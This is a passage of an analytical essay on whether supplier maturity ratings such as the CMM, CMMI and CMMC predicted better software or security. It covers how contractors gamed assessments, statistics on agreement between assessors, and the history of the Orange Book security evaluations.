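Published success stories are especially weak evidence that higher ratings meant better software. One Motorola unit cut its defects from 890 to 126 per million lines (in a standardised measure) as it moved from Level 2 to Level 5, according to figures that Agrawal and Chari quote. But El Emam and Goldenson point out that companies whose programmes failed are very unlikely to publicise their failure. Many could not do so anyway, because organisations at low levels seldom keep reliable records of defects or effort. In one survey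 that El Emam and Goldenson cite, fewer than 75 of 300 measurement programmes started since 1980 counted as successful in 1990. Much of the evidence therefore omits the least disciplined companies, which a purchasing rule most needs to change.

Studies that compare one organisation with itself over time avoid part of this problem, so the division that Harter and colleagues studied provides the best evidence that better practices cause better results. But that division had "aggressively pursued" improvement, in the words of the 1998 paper. El Emam and Goldenson list management commitment and the involvement of technical staff among the most important conditions for success. A buyer cannot make a supplier's engineers take design reviews seriously just by requiring them.

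However, the customer supervised the division closely. Its auditors helped rate the division's maturity, and it ran its own tests and checked the defect counts. The contract also required the developer to fix severe defects quickly once the software was in use. This supervision may have contributed to the gains, and few buyers provide it, so a government that asks only for a certificate should not expect the same results.

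Even organisations that commission an assessment for their own improvement often change less than they hope. In the survey by Goldenson and colleagues, more than 70% of respondents said their organisation had made changes, at least in pilot projects. But only 31% reported substantial or marked success in dealing with the problems assessors had found, and 44% reported limited success or almost none. A supplier that wants only the rating would probably have less success.

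The evidence is therefore stronger for some steps between a buyer's demand and better software than for others. Once a company really changes how it works, it can expect fewer defects, probably a modest saving in effort, and costs and schedules closer to plan. Assessments lead some willing companies to make such changes. None of these studies measured whether a buyer's demand has the same effect on unwilling companies. To find out, researchers would have to compare suppliers covered by a rule, before and after it took effect, with similar suppliers it didn't cover. The Defense Department's 1999 policy offered a chance to do this because it covered the largest programmes but not smaller ones.

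## How did suppliers win ratings without improving?

A company that needed Level 3 to compete for a defence contract could spend years changing how it worked, or it could look for a shortcut to the rating. Koch's 2004 investigation, published in a magazine for corporate technology managers, describes most of these shortcuts. His sources were mainly assessors who had seen companies use them, but some spoke anonymously, and nobody counted how often this happened.

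### Misleading the assessors

Contractors could cram for the 1987 questionnaire, and Jesse Martak's group at Westinghouse had done so. In 1991 he warned his managers that the questionnaire's replacement was different and that they could not fool a good lead assessor. He then led the group to Level 4 and later became an assessor himself.

Interviews are harder to cram for, but a company can still coach its staff. David Constant, a lead assessor, found that managers at one company had told all the developers what to say. He restarted the interviews, naming each interviewee only just before the conversation began. He thought the company was very good and would easily have earned its level without the coaching. Coaching is therefore weak evidence that a supplier has something to hide, but it makes good and bad suppliers harder to tell apart.

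Defence buyers who ran their own evaluations had similar trouble. *Can you trust software capability evaluations?* (O'Connell, 2000) reports that contractors coached staff, gave deliberately vague answers and supplied too much detail. The last two tactics probably worked because visits lasted only three days, and a team that had to repeat its questions or search through binders for a single record had little time left to look for weaknesses.

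O'Connell also lists inappropriate sample projects as a problem. The missile-defence guide by Fife and colleagues offered some protection, since the evaluators chose which three projects to examine. But they chose from fewer than ten that the bidder had described, so a company with 40 projects could presumably leave out its worst ones.

### Stretching a genuine rating

Some suppliers had a real rating but exaggerated what it covered. Searching a news database, Koch quickly found four companies, Cognizant, Patni, Satyam and Zensar, that advertised "enterprise CMM 5" without explaining which projects the assessors had examined, even though Jay Douglass of the Software Engineering Institute told him that nobody would claim a level for a whole company. Every services company Koch interviewed made a similar claim, although assessors had looked at only a sample of its projects.

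Suppliers argued that a sample of projects should show how all of them work, because from Level 3 upwards the whole organisation is supposed to use one standard process. That is reasonable if everyone follows the process and the company stays much the same. However, some Indian suppliers were hiring 50 to 60 developers a week, or close to 3,000 a year, and the rating could not be much evidence of how these new staff worked until they had learned the process.

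Old ratings, which never expired under the original CMM, had the same weakness. Most of the experts Koch consulted thought a rating more than two years old was probably wrong. *Shawn Presson's Response to Christopher Koch's Article in CIO* (Presson, 2004) argued that a merger or high staff turnover could undermine a rating only six weeks old.

### Buying and inventing ratings

An assessor to whom Koch gives the pseudonym Jane Smith described a meeting in about 1994 with a company that needed a Level 2 rating to bid for Defense Department contracts. She had already concluded that the company was at Level 1. An executive asked her, "How much for a Level 2?" Smith walked out, but a second assessor stayed, and the company got its rating. Koch does not confirm the story, and Smith did not see what happened after she left.

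Frank Koch, an assessor who spoke under his own name, said consultancies in China had promised their clients a particular level and then expected him to award it, so he stopped working with them. The Institute acknowledged only one recent case of revoking an assessor's licence, for improperly awarding a Level 4. That is only weak evidence that corruption was rare, because longtime assessors said the Institute had seldom acted on its threats in the early days.

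The simplest method was to make up a rating. Ron Radice, an assessor and former Institute official, worked with a Chicago company whose offshore supplier, which he declined to name, claimed Level 4 but had never been assessed. Douglass was sure that some companies claiming Level 5 had never submitted results to the Institute.

### Why buyers could not easily check

When a company commissioned an assessment of itself, even the lead assessor could be an employee. One lead assessor anonymously told Koch that team members had conflicting objectives: they had to judge their colleagues fairly while their employer wanted a certain level. An outside assessor was more independent but still had a client to please. Presson advised buyers to ask who had paid for the assessment.

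The Software Engineering Institute received results from the assessors it authorised but kept those results confidential. Its spokesman, Bill Pollak, told Route Fifty that a federally funded research centre had to avoid appearing to certify whatever results a company chose to publish. The institute could confirm only that an authorised assessor and a trained team had carried out the assessment. It also refused to say which assessors it had disciplined. The model was in the public domain, and other organisations had designed their own assessments based on it.

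The Route Fifty editorial *Maintain control* (2002) compared the situation to the 1960s hi-fi market, where a manufacturer could advertise a 25-watt amplifier as having 150 watts of "peak music power".

A customer could ask the supplier for the assessor's final findings, but few did, and the supplier could refuse. The findings had no standard format, and another anonymous assessor complained that companies often wanted her to condense them into shallow slides that could hide important details.

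Koch contrasted this with ISO 9000, a family of quality-management standards. He said the body overseeing certification in the United States required companies to be reassessed every six months and reassessed its assessors every year. Watts Humphrey replied that nobody had asked the Institute to play such a role, and that buyers would still have to do their own research. Presson also blamed buyers, for demanding a number without learning what it meant. Both had a point, but the Institute was withholding the records that would have made that research much easier.

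### The CMMI's repairs

The CMMI's disclosure statements, reviews of each assessment and three-year limit on ratings closed some of these gaps. The statements also named everyone who took part in an assessment. The Institute also required more training for assessors and began drafting a code of ethics with them. Buyers can now check a public list of ratings that companies have agreed to publish.

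| Method | Main repair | What a supplier could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing a rating | Public list | Rely on buyers not to look |
| Citing an old rating | Three-year expiry | Change greatly within three years |
| Claiming a company-wide level | Disclosure statement | Keep the statement from customers, at least under the 2004 rules |
| Buying a rating | Review of each assessment | Find an assessor who files false but consistent records |
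| Offering unrepresentative projects | Broader sampling from 2006 | Prepare the likely projects well in advance |
| Coaching, vagueness and excess detail | More training for assessors | Try it on a less experienced team |

Nobody appears to have measured whether the repairs reduced gaming. Koch's examples mostly concern the original CMM, so they cannot answer the question. The repairs probably worked best against claims that a buyer could check against a record, such as a claim to a rating that had expired. They were weaker where the record itself came from a dishonest assessor or a well-rehearsed team.

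### Paperwork without dishonesty

Suppliers could comply on paper without lying. At a conference, Presson met an employee of an offshore company that had a Level 4 rating and more than 300 projects. Each project had written its own guidelines for adapting the company's standard process, and each set was about as thick as the Manhattan telephone directory. The projects varied so much that the company could not use measurements from one to judge another, as Level 4 is meant to allow. Presson doubted that the company deserved even Level 3.

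The story comes from one conversation, and Presson never inspected the company. He did not think its managers were bad people. They had to do something they did not understand, and afterwards someone told them they had succeeded.

James Bach, a process specialist at the software company Borland, thought the CMM itself encouraged this. In *The Immaturity of CMM*, Bach (1994) argued that a company that makes its methods official often ends up with two processes, a simplified one for show and a richer one that staff actually use and have to hide.

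### Did the model reward the wrong things?

Bach's broader criticism was that the CMM gave more weight to documented process than to skill. He pointed out that nobody has written step-by-step instructions that make a person good at chess, and he thought software problems were at least as complex. Useful habits such as mentoring earned no credit at Level 1, because the model defined that level only as the absence of Level 2.

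Bach also thought the model had no place for innovation. Companies like Microsoft and Borland rarely managed their requirements documents as formally as Level 2 demanded, so he expected them to rate at Level 1, alongside failed start-ups. An unnamed member of a government audit team told him that IBM scored well. IBM was then mishandling a major air traffic control project for the Federal Aviation Administration.

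Bill Curtis, one of the CMM's main contributors, replied in *A Mature View of the CMM*, accusing Bach of criticising key practices he had not studied. Bach says in his essay that he had not reviewed the long document describing them. Curtis argued that the model was meant to help talented people coordinate their work, since poor coordination ruins many well-staffed projects, and that a disciplined schedule also gives engineers time to try new ideas. He said the model was for established organisations whose customers expect reliable products on the promised date, and he did not recommend it for research laboratories or garage start-ups.

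As for the successful personal-computer companies, Curtis replied that most of those advertising in 1983 had since disappeared. The survivors were notorious for late and defective products, and some guaranteed only that the disk worked.

Later research on defects supports Curtis on coordination, because the benefits were greatest on large and complex projects. It also contradicts Bach's statement, in a 2019 preface to the essay, that there was no actual evidence for the CMM. Bach's argument is more persuasive for small teams doing novel work, which the studies hardly covered. Even in 1994 he allowed that the CMM might suit its original purpose of judging government contractors, and by 1999 he had softened part of his argument, calling the CMM useful as a list of issues to consider and harmful only as a philosophy.

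Curtis answered the point about IBM by saying that company officials had admitted the trouble came from bypassing many of their standard processes to meet the customer's unrealistic schedule. This defends the processes, but it is less reassuring for buyers than he seems to have intended. If IBM really did have a high rating, the rating did not predict whether the company would follow its processes under pressure, which is one of the main things a buyer wants to know.

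### When staff found the process helpful

Paul Adler, a management researcher, asked developers what working under the CMM was like. His draft paper *Practice and Process* (2003) draws on interviews with 15 to 22 people in each of four units of a large software services company. Two units were at or near Level 5, and the other two were at or approaching Level 3.

Nobody disputed that the paperwork was a burden. In one unit the process documents filled about eight feet of shelving, and a developer in another complained that two hours of coding could require two days of documentation, though Adler suspected some exaggeration. Still, many developers came to value the rules. In Adler's published chapter on the same units, one developer who was "pretty allergic to all this paperwork" conceded that it helped, since dozens of people might have to work on the same code and the instructions had already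 gone through many revisions by the time he saw them.

Staff tended to accept a process they had helped to write and to resent one that managers imposed. The first unit to reach Level 5 had tried both approaches. In the late 1980s its managers issued a thick set of standards and concentrated on making people conform, but an outside evaluation in 1991 still put the unit at Level 1. The unit then involved its working engineers in improving the process, gave projects more freedom, and reached Level 5 in 1998, although its customer had never required a rating.

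How managers used the error records also mattered. Developers and testers disliked recording errors, and one interviewee warned that managers must not use the records to punish people. If they do, staff have a reason to record fewer errors, and the records become less accurate as the process becomes stricter.

The two less mature units both faced pressure from buyers. One had won its contract in 1998 by promising to reach Level 3 within 18 months, and it copied policies, handbooks and a quality-assurance function from the Level 5 unit. In late 1999, a manager or engineer who had moved from the Level 5 unit told Adler that these were still largely a shell, with little support from staff. The unit received its Level 3 rating in early 2000. It may have improved a good deal in those few months, but the sequence is what one would expect if it had complied only on paper.

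The other unit needed an outside evaluation to bid for a very large defence contract, and its own check suggested it was at Level 1. It increased its quality-assurance staff from three to eight and set up teams in each department to document how people worked. Every week, staff took turns presenting their part of the process to one another, and one said this had created a real sense of community. The unit reached Level 3 by the end of 1999. Pressure from a buyer can therefore start a real improvement, at least when the supplier lets its staff shape the response.

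In a 1999 survey at the first Level 5 unit, 79% of those who had taken part in a CMM audit thought the effort was well worth it, compared with 58% of those who had not. Only 260 of the 850 questionnaires came back, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer. *Enabling Process Discipline* (Adler, McGarry and colleagues, 2005) reached similar conclusions about two Computer Sciences Corporation units that rose to Level 5, probably from the same research. It identified four conditions for success: a strong business reason to seek the rating, lasting management commitment, broad staff participation, and efforts to win developers over to the new way of working. A buyer can supply the business reason, but the other three conditions depend on the supplier.

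### When the number becomes the goal

Bach called the pursuit of a higher level for its own sake "level envy", and on this point Curtis largely agreed. In the early 1990s Curtis often heard executives announce "Level 5 by 1995!", and by mid-decade they had lowered the target to Level 2 or 3. He observed that programmes aimed at reaching a level train people to answer "yes" to specific questions. At the next assessment everyone has a stake in the result, so the answers are "canned" and the company no longer learns what is wrong with its work.

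The Software Engineering Institute tried to avoid this by training government evaluators to compare bidders' strengths and weaknesses without assigning a maturity level. Buyers wanted the level anyway, because it was simple. Humphrey told Koch that "someone's going to cheat" when a simple number is involved and a lot of money is at stake.

When a contract depends on a rating, a supplier has reason to raise the rating in the easiest way available, and real improvement is usually harder than the alternatives. Blocking one shortcut makes the next easiest more attractive. The repairs to the CMMI made it riskier to invent, stretch or buy a rating, because each of these involves a false statement that someone might check. They could do much less about a company whose engineers fill in a risk register as required and then make their decisions without looking at it. Every document in that company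 is genuine, so an assessor has to judge whether the documents affect the work, and honest assessors can disagree about that.

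## Would two assessors give the same rating?

After a convincing interview with a project manager, one honest assessor may believe that a team uses its risk register, while another may notice that the team ignored it in the project's last three big decisions. If the assessment is only one factor in an award, their disagreement changes the bidder's score slightly. If companies need a certain rating to bid, and the scoring is as strict as the CMMI's, the disagreement can decide whether the company is eligible.

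El Emam and Goldenson (1998), in *SPICE*, treat a company's rating as one of many that it might have received from repeated assessments. Some of the variation between those ratings would be due to chance. A buyer who ignores this may reject a bidder for scoring below a rival when a second assessment would have ranked them the other way round. If other agencies then reuse the findings, the company can lose several contracts because of one unlucky rating.

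### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the share of companies on which two teams agree, but this flatters them, since two teams tossing coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, allows for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when the teams always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance would predict, and negative when they agree less often.

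Suppose two teams each judge the same 50 firms against Level 3:

| | Team B passes | Team B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A passes | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Team A fails | 5 | 20 | 25 |

The two teams agree on 40 of the 50 firms, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each team passes half the firms, so by chance both would pass a given firm with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and both would fail it with the same probability. Chance agreement is therefore 0.50, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. Researchers often call values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", values up to 0.80 "substantial" and higher values "almost perfect", though these boundaries are arbitrary.

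A firm that Team A has passed has, on average, a one-in-five chance of failing with Team B, but the risk is probably much higher for firms near the pass mark. The table would look the same if 15 firms were clearly good enough, 15 clearly were not, and the other 20 were so close to the pass mark that each team's verdict was a coin toss. The teams would agree on all 30 clear cases. Of the 20 close ones, they would on average both pass five, both fail five and split on ten. An eligibility requirement may push more firms towards the pass mark, since a company that needs only Level 3 has little reason to do more than the minimum.

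Kappa also depends on the mix of firms. If both teams passed 40 of the 50 firms and each passed a different five of the other ten, they would still agree 80% of the time. But each would have passed 45 firms, so chance agreement would be 0.82 and kappa would be −0.11. The low figure is fair because the teams never agreed on a failure, so their ratings give no evidence that they could recognise a weak firm.

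### The argument over the 1987 questionnaire

In *A critical look at software capability evaluations*, Bollinger and McGowan (1991) examined the statistical reliability of the Defense Department's grading method. They concluded that it was so "seriously and fundamentally flawed" that the Software Engineering Institute should abandon it rather than repair it.

At the time, a company's level depended on 85 yes-or-no answers, and answering no to two starred questions could keep a project at Level 1. Honest assessors could easily differ on one of these, such as whether the company had a formal procedure for estimating software size. If a team worked from a two-page checklist, one assessor might count it as a formal procedure and another might not.

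In the same issue of the journal, Humphrey and Curtis (1991), in *Comments on 'a critical look'*, replied that the Institute told its evaluators not to base their award recommendations on maturity grades. They also thought that Bollinger and McGowan had misunderstood the purpose of the evaluations and the statistics behind the levels. This is a good answer when a buyer reads the findings and weighs them against the rest of the bid, but it does not help a company that faces an eligibility requirement, because the grade alone determines whether it qualifies.

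Humphrey and Curtis also reported a reliability figure, an internal consistency of 0.9 for the questions at Levels 2 and 3, according to *The Internal Consistencies of the 1987 SEI Maturity Questionnaire* by Fusaro, El Emam and Smith. Internal consistency is how strongly answers to different questions correlate. It is usually measured by Cronbach's alpha, which runs from 0 to 1, and 0.9 is a common minimum for important decisions. Fusaro and colleagues checked the claim using answers from two groups of about 40 software maintainers and estimated 0.94 for all 85 questions.

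That is a high figure, but it owes a lot to the length of the questionnaire. If r is the average correlation between two questions and N is the number of questions, then

alpha = N × r ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × r)

With 85 questions, Cronbach's alpha reaches 0.94 when the average correlation between answers is only about 0.16. A total score from many loosely related answers can be stable even though the individual answers are not, and a company's level could depend on two of those answers. Alpha also does not measure whether two assessors would accept the same answers.

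Bollinger and McGowan (2009) returned to the subject 18 years later in *A Critical Look at Software Capability Evaluations*. They still thought 85 yes-or-no questions were an "astonishingly sparse data set" for a label that could bar a company from federal contracts. They viewed the CMMI more favorably, considering it the best available list of necessary conditions for building important software, though not a sufficient one.

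### The SPICE trials

The best evidence on whether assessors agree comes from trials of a related international standard, ISO/IEC 15504. The standard grew out of a project called SPICE (Software Process Improvement and Capability dEtermination), which aimed to combine the existing assessment methods and test the result before it became a full standard. SPICE grades each process separately, so a company might have a higher level for project planning than for peer reviews. Assessors give ratings of "not", "partially", "largely" or "fully", and these ratings determine the level of the process.

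To measure agreement, the researchers had two assessors attend the same interviews and read the same documents. Each assessor took notes and rated the processes alone before the two met to settle on a joint rating.

In 1996, *Assessor Agreement in Rating SPICE Processes*, by El Emam, Briand and Smith, compared two assessors' ratings of 15 processes at a British aircraft manufacturer, where a group of 50 people worked on software for testing aircraft electronics on the ground. One assessor came from the company and the other from outside. The researchers required kappa to be above 0.4 by a statistically convincing margin. Nine processes met this standard, four of them with perfect agreement. The table shows three of those nine and all six that did not meet it.

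| Process | Identical ratings | Kappa | Met the standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing resources and schedule | 100% | 1.00 | Yes |
| Configuration management | 93% | 0.92 | Yes |
| Project planning | 88% | 0.79 | Yes |
| Integrating and testing software | 94% | 0.65 | No |
| Peer reviews | 74% | 0.50 | No |
| Defining the standard process | 50% | 0.37 | No |
| Implementing the design | 57% | 0.33 | No |
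| Quality assurance | 52% | 0.28 | No |
| Maintaining the system | 16% | −0.13 | No |

The result for integrating and testing software is probably a statistical quirk, since nearly all the ratings were the same, which left little variation to test. The other failures are more worrying. For maintenance, the company's own assessor, its chief systems designer, gave much lower ratings than the outsider. For quality assurance and process definition, the same outside assessor was consistently stricter than the insider. The insider who disagreed about quality assurance said he knew things that the interviewees had not mentioned. For peer reviews and implementing the design, neither assessor was consistently stricter, so the descriptions of the practices may have been unclear, or the assessors may have had too little evidence.

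Differences in strictness between assessment teams matter less when a buyer compares bidders than when it enforces a fixed level. If one team visits every contender, as Humphrey and colleagues proposed in 1987, its strictness affects them all. If the buyer requires Level 3 and several teams do the assessments, a company assessed by a stricter team is at a disadvantage. The disagreements also matter to anyone relying on CMM levels, because they concerned quality assurance, which belongs to Level 2, and peer reviews and process definition, which belong to Level 3. A company needs all three to reach Level 3.

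Agreement was better in the second phase of the trials. *The Reliability of ISO/IEC PDTR 15504 Assessments* (Simon, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) covers two assessments at the French drug company Sanofi, in which the same two outside assessors rated a total of 40 examples of 12 processes. They rated each example on five attributes, such as whether the company managed the work to a schedule and whether it provided skilled staff. Kappa ranged from 0.60 to 0.86 for the attributes and was 0.70 for the resulting levels.

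These were weighted kappas, which treat a small disagreement, such as "largely" against "fully", as less serious than a large one. That is reasonable for a general measure of agreement, but a small disagreement can still change a process's level. For example, a process needed "fully" on the attribute for basic performance to reach Level 2. The two assessors had also worked together before, so another pair might agree less often.

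A simpler scale does not reliably improve agreement between assessors. At the aircraft company, merging the four points into two raised kappa from 0.33 to 0.68 for implementing the design but lowered it from 0.28 to 0.19 for quality assurance. At Sanofi, the four-point scale did as well as or better than the two-point scale on every attribute.

Disagreement takes time to settle, and El Emam, Simon and colleagues (1998), in *Cost Implications of Interrater Agreement for Software Process Assessments*, used the Sanofi assessments to estimate how much. For processes that span a whole organisation, such as providing skilled staff, they found roughly this relationship:

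person-minutes spent reaching consensus = 70 − 125 × (share of ratings that matched − 0.71)

For organisation-wide processes, each further disagreement among the five ratings added about 25 person-minutes, but this is a rough estimate because only ten of the 40 examples were organisation-wide. For processes within a single project, disagreement made no detectable difference to the time taken. The assessors did not agree more when they spent longer gathering evidence. They spent slightly longer on the examples they later disagreed about, presumably because they already felt unsure.

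A buyer could lose far more from an error that turns away the better bidder than from a few extra hours of assessors' time. The researchers could not measure that loss because nobody in these trials was awarding a contract.

### Why ratings could still vary in competitions

Most of these figures are respectable, which may seem to conflict with complaints that defence buyers' ratings were inconsistent. El Emam and Goldenson mention that another researcher, Card, had already asked whether Software Capability Evaluations were repeatable.

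However, Simon and colleagues point out that the trials measured the reliability of ratings, not of whole assessments, because both assessors saw the same evidence, including answers to questions that only one of them had thought to ask. Separate interviews would have been a harder test, but they would have cost more, and staff might have learned from the first interview what to say in the second. In a competition, two defence teams visiting the same bidder could choose different projects, interview different people and read different documents, and so reach different ratings even if they would have agreed perfectly on the same evidence.

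The companies in the trials also had no contract at stake, so their staff had less reason to be vague or to rehearse their answers. But defence buyers used teams that had to agree on their findings, and El Emam and colleagues thought it reasonable to expect joint ratings to be more reliable than individual ones.

Fusaro and colleagues knew of no published study of agreement between assessors using the Software Engineering Institute's own methods. A later trial of the CMMI came closer. Jung and Goldenson (2002), in *The Internal Consistency of Key Process Areas in the Capability Maturity Model*, report that two parallel teams prepared their own findings for a full Level 5 assessment and differed on only 5 of 79 goals. All five differences came from difficulty interpreting material new to the model. This agreement is impressive, but under the strict scoring rule a single disputed goal could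 still move a company from Level 5 to Level 4, or even to Level 1 if the goal belonged to a Level 2 area.

### Does the CMM measure one thing?

A single overall grade makes most sense if maturity is a single quality that a company has more or less of. Jung and Goldenson tested this on 676 assessments that companies had undergone for their own improvement between January 2000 and April 2002. They used factor analysis, which finds groups of items that tend to go together, and found three groups. The Level 2 areas formed a group about managing individual projects, the Level 3 areas formed one about processes shared across the organisation, and the Level 4 and 5 areas together formed one about managing by measurement. Internal consistency was above 0.9 within each group.

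This supports the way the CMM sorts its areas into Levels 2 and 3, but the way companies prepare could also explain it. Companies usually work towards one level at a time and try to have all its areas ready before the assessors arrive, so the areas of a level would tend to pass together even if the Institute had grouped them arbitrarily.

If the three groups are real, a single grade is too coarse at the bottom of the scale and perhaps too fine at the top. Three separate grades would show when a company at Level 1 already has excellent shared processes, and would still be easier to compare than a profile of every process area. At the top, buyers have little reason from the data to treat Level 5 as a different quality from Level 4, although some private customers insisted on Level 5. The data on this are limited, because only 78 of the assessments covered every level and 52 of those companies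 passed everything. Jung and Goldenson accept that companies may still do best to master the Level 4 areas first.

### Reliability and validity

Assessors could agree perfectly and still be measuring the wrong thing. Reliability is the extent to which repeated measurements give the same result, and validity is the extent to which they measure what the assessor wants to know. El Emam and Goldenson give the example of testing children's intelligence by how far they can throw a stone. The distances might be very consistent from one day to the next, but they wouldn't measure intelligence. A reliable measurement can also be wrong by the same amount every time, as with a fuel gauge that always reads ten litres too high.

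A rating must be reasonably reliable to be valid, although reliability alone is not enough. If a grade depends mostly on which assessor visits, it cannot also depend closely on how the company works. Random error in ratings also tends to make real relationships look weaker, so the link between maturity and software quality may be somewhat stronger than it appears in studies that use imperfect ratings.

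Efforts to make ratings more consistent can make them less valid. Two assessors will almost always agree on whether a company has a signed risk policy. They are more likely to disagree about whether the policy affects what the company's engineers do, which is what the buyer needs to know. A scheme's organisers can reduce disagreement by asking more about documents and less about the work, but suppliers can then pass with paperwork alone.

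## What happened when governments graded their suppliers' security?

Security practices can be easier to grade than management practices. If a company says its staff need a second proof of identity to log in, an assessor can try to log in without one, and another assessor should get the same result. The US government began grading computer security in 1983, four years before the first CMM questionnaire, starting with products rather than the companies that made them.

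### The Orange Book

In the 1960s, a military agency could protect secret data by locking the computer in a vault. Agencies then moved to shared machines, and because some users had no security clearance, the machine itself had to keep them out of secret files. The Defense Department spent much of the 1970s paying researchers and contractors to build such systems. Late in the decade, it decided instead to publish criteria that commercial vendors could meet with their own products.

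The *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book, came out in August 1983. Steven Lipner, who reviewed it before publication, tells its history in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*. The evaluation counts below come from his data and include repeat evaluations of some products.

| Class | Main requirement | Evaluations completed, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| D | None | – |
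| C1 | Users can control who opens their files | 1 |
| C2 | The system also logs what each user does and clears out deleted data | 32 |
| B1 | The system labels classified data and enforces the labels | 28 |
| B2 | The system has a clearly structured design | 6 |
| B3 | The security core is small enough to analyse fully | 5 |
| A1 | The vendor has verified the design mathematically | 4 |

The main divide is between C2 and B1. On a C2 system, people who can open a secret file can share it with anyone, deliberately or by mistake. A B1 system enforces the file's label whatever the user wants, so a program that has read secret data cannot write it into a file that an uncleared person can open. Officials called B1 "training wheels" and expected vendors to move quickly to B2 and above.

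To earn a class, a vendor submitted its product to a centre at the National Security Agency (NSA). A team from the government and its research centres examined the product and its documents to decide whether it met the requirements. Many vendors had discussed the criteria with officials for years and thought they knew what to expect. IBM was surprised in 1984, when the evaluators placed its access-control product, RACF, in C1, although a draft of the book had named it as a candidate for C2. People at the time blamed the lack of one feature, a guarantee that new files contained no data left over from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought this feature would slow the system too much, but a rival product had it and earned C2 at about the same time.

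That requirement was at least clear from the text. Others were unclear because the final version of the criteria left out the drafts' examples of real systems, and the people applying it had not written it. For example, C2 systems had to control access to "named objects", and evaluators and vendors argued over whether these included the channels that programs use to pass messages to each other. An online forum for such questions collected more than 2,500 entries, including one from 1988 that defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security".

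The paperwork also grew. The book required little documentation for C2 and B1 products, but by the mid-1980s evaluators insisted on detailed design documents because they could not otherwise understand the systems well enough to judge them. Vendors hired staff or contractors to write these documents, which satisfied the evaluators but did not guide the programmers. CMM suppliers later did much the same, though the security evaluators had a good reason to ask for the documents.

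### What the purchasing mandate achieved

By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had passed at B2 or above. Vendors had built or started others, but few customers wanted them. Digital Equipment cancelled its high-security system that year for lack of a market, and IBM gave away a B2 system rather than continue to sell it. Businesses did not want the labels, which did not suit all military work either. In a Navy experiment with secure messaging, a system that strictly followed the underlying rules was almost unusable.

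The government had meanwhile promoted a lower class, C2. A 1987 policy with the slogan "C2 by '92" required agencies that processed national security information to use C2 systems. Vendors completed 20 evaluations in the seven years to 1990 and 56 in the next eight. Lipner thinks the policy worked almost by default, because most vendors had their standard operating system evaluated at C2 and agencies could hardly buy one that had not been evaluated. The government could therefore get vendors to make modest changes to products they already sold, but it could not create a market for products that businesses did not want and its own agencies rarely bought.

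The features that C2 required are common today, but Lipner leaves open whether vendors would have added them anyway. When researchers began demonstrating security flaws in commercial products in the late 1990s, evaluated products fared no better than unevaluated ones.

By then, vendors also had to go through a second evaluation, under separate criteria, to sell in Europe. An international scheme, the Common Criteria, replaced both sets of criteria from 1999. It still required design documents for years, until its members concluded that the detailed examinations brought no benefit. In 2014 its American branch announced that broad evaluations of operating systems were not worth their cost, and limited itself to testing specific features.

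Lipner concludes that the Orange Book probably did more harm than good, partly because it diverted security researchers into unproductive work. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, is a little less critical in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, where he calls security standards and testing "at best a partial success" but still the closest thing to an answer that anyone has. He attributes many of the failures to politics and policy, and suggests that AI safety standards may succeed or fail for similar reasons. The Orange Book's history is consistent with this. The evaluators were competent and the criteria were demanding, but the government never bought enough of the most secure systems to make them worth building.

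### Security on the contractor's word

The government's largest attempt to grade suppliers' own security came much later. Defence contractors hold a lot of sensitive but unclassified information, such as technical drawings. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) explains that since 2016 the Defense Department has required contractors holding such information to meet 110 security requirements written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Until recently the department relied mostly on self-attestation, which meant that contractors promised to meet the requirements and usually nobody inspected them.

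The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019), requested by the Secretary of Defense, examined whether contractors had adequate controls against internal and external threats. The auditors selected 26 contractors, but only nine had contracts they could evaluate, according to a summary by NDIA, a defence industry association (*DoD OIG Releases Report on Audit of Contractor CUI Controls*, 2019). Contractors had reported 248 cyber incidents to the DoD between March 2015 and June 2018.

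The nine contractors audited had not consistently put the required security controls in place. Inside Defense, a trade news service, gives the example of multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Nine companies are too few to show how common such gaps were, but another audit found similar failures among contractors doing military research. The auditors also found that the military services and defence agencies had no process for verifying contractors' security, so the department could not have known whether the nine were typical.

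### From five levels to three

Congress told the department to create a consistent framework, and in 2020 it launched the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). The first version drew heavily on the CMM. Carnegie Mellon University helped write it, and it had five levels, rising to 171 practices at the top. Contractors also had to show that security was part of how they worked. They needed written policies at Level 2 and a resourced plan at Level 3. Level 4 required them to review how well their practices worked, and Level 5 to standardise and improve them across the organisation. An outside assessor would check every contractor at every level.

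Contractors objected that the framework was too complex, had too many requirements and cost too much, especially because of the outside assessments. Small businesses, which make up about three-quarters of the defence industrial base, were particularly worried. In November 2021 the department announced a simpler version with three levels. It dropped the maturity requirements and the practices that went beyond NIST's, and let some contractors assess themselves. F1 Networks' *Game Changing CMMC News*, a small vendor's notes on the announcement, records that the department also suspended its pilots until it had written new rules.

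The levels in the current CMMC depend on how sensitive the contractor's information is, so despite its name, it is not a maturity model in the CMM's sense. A company at Level 1 may simply handle nothing that needs more protection.

| Level | Information the contractor handles | Requirements | Assessor under the full design | Assessor since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information | 15 | The contractor, every year | The contractor, every year |
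| 2 | Sensitive but unclassified | 110 | The contractor or, for defence-related information, an outside firm, every three years | The contractor, every three years |
| 3 | The most critical of this information | 134 | A government team, every three years | None, as the requirement is suspended |

Dropping the maturity requirements made the scheme cheaper and probably made assessors' verdicts more consistent. But a control that works on the day of the assessment may lapse when the person who maintains it leaves. To guard against this, CMMC requires a company official to affirm every year that the company still complies, which again relies on the company's word.

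The scheme also relaxed the all-or-nothing scoring that made the CMM harsh. A contractor at Level 2 may receive a conditional status despite certain gaps, but it must close them within 180 days. This resembles the improvement plans that defence buyers accepted under the 1999 software policy, but the deadline is firmer.

### The suspended third-party phase

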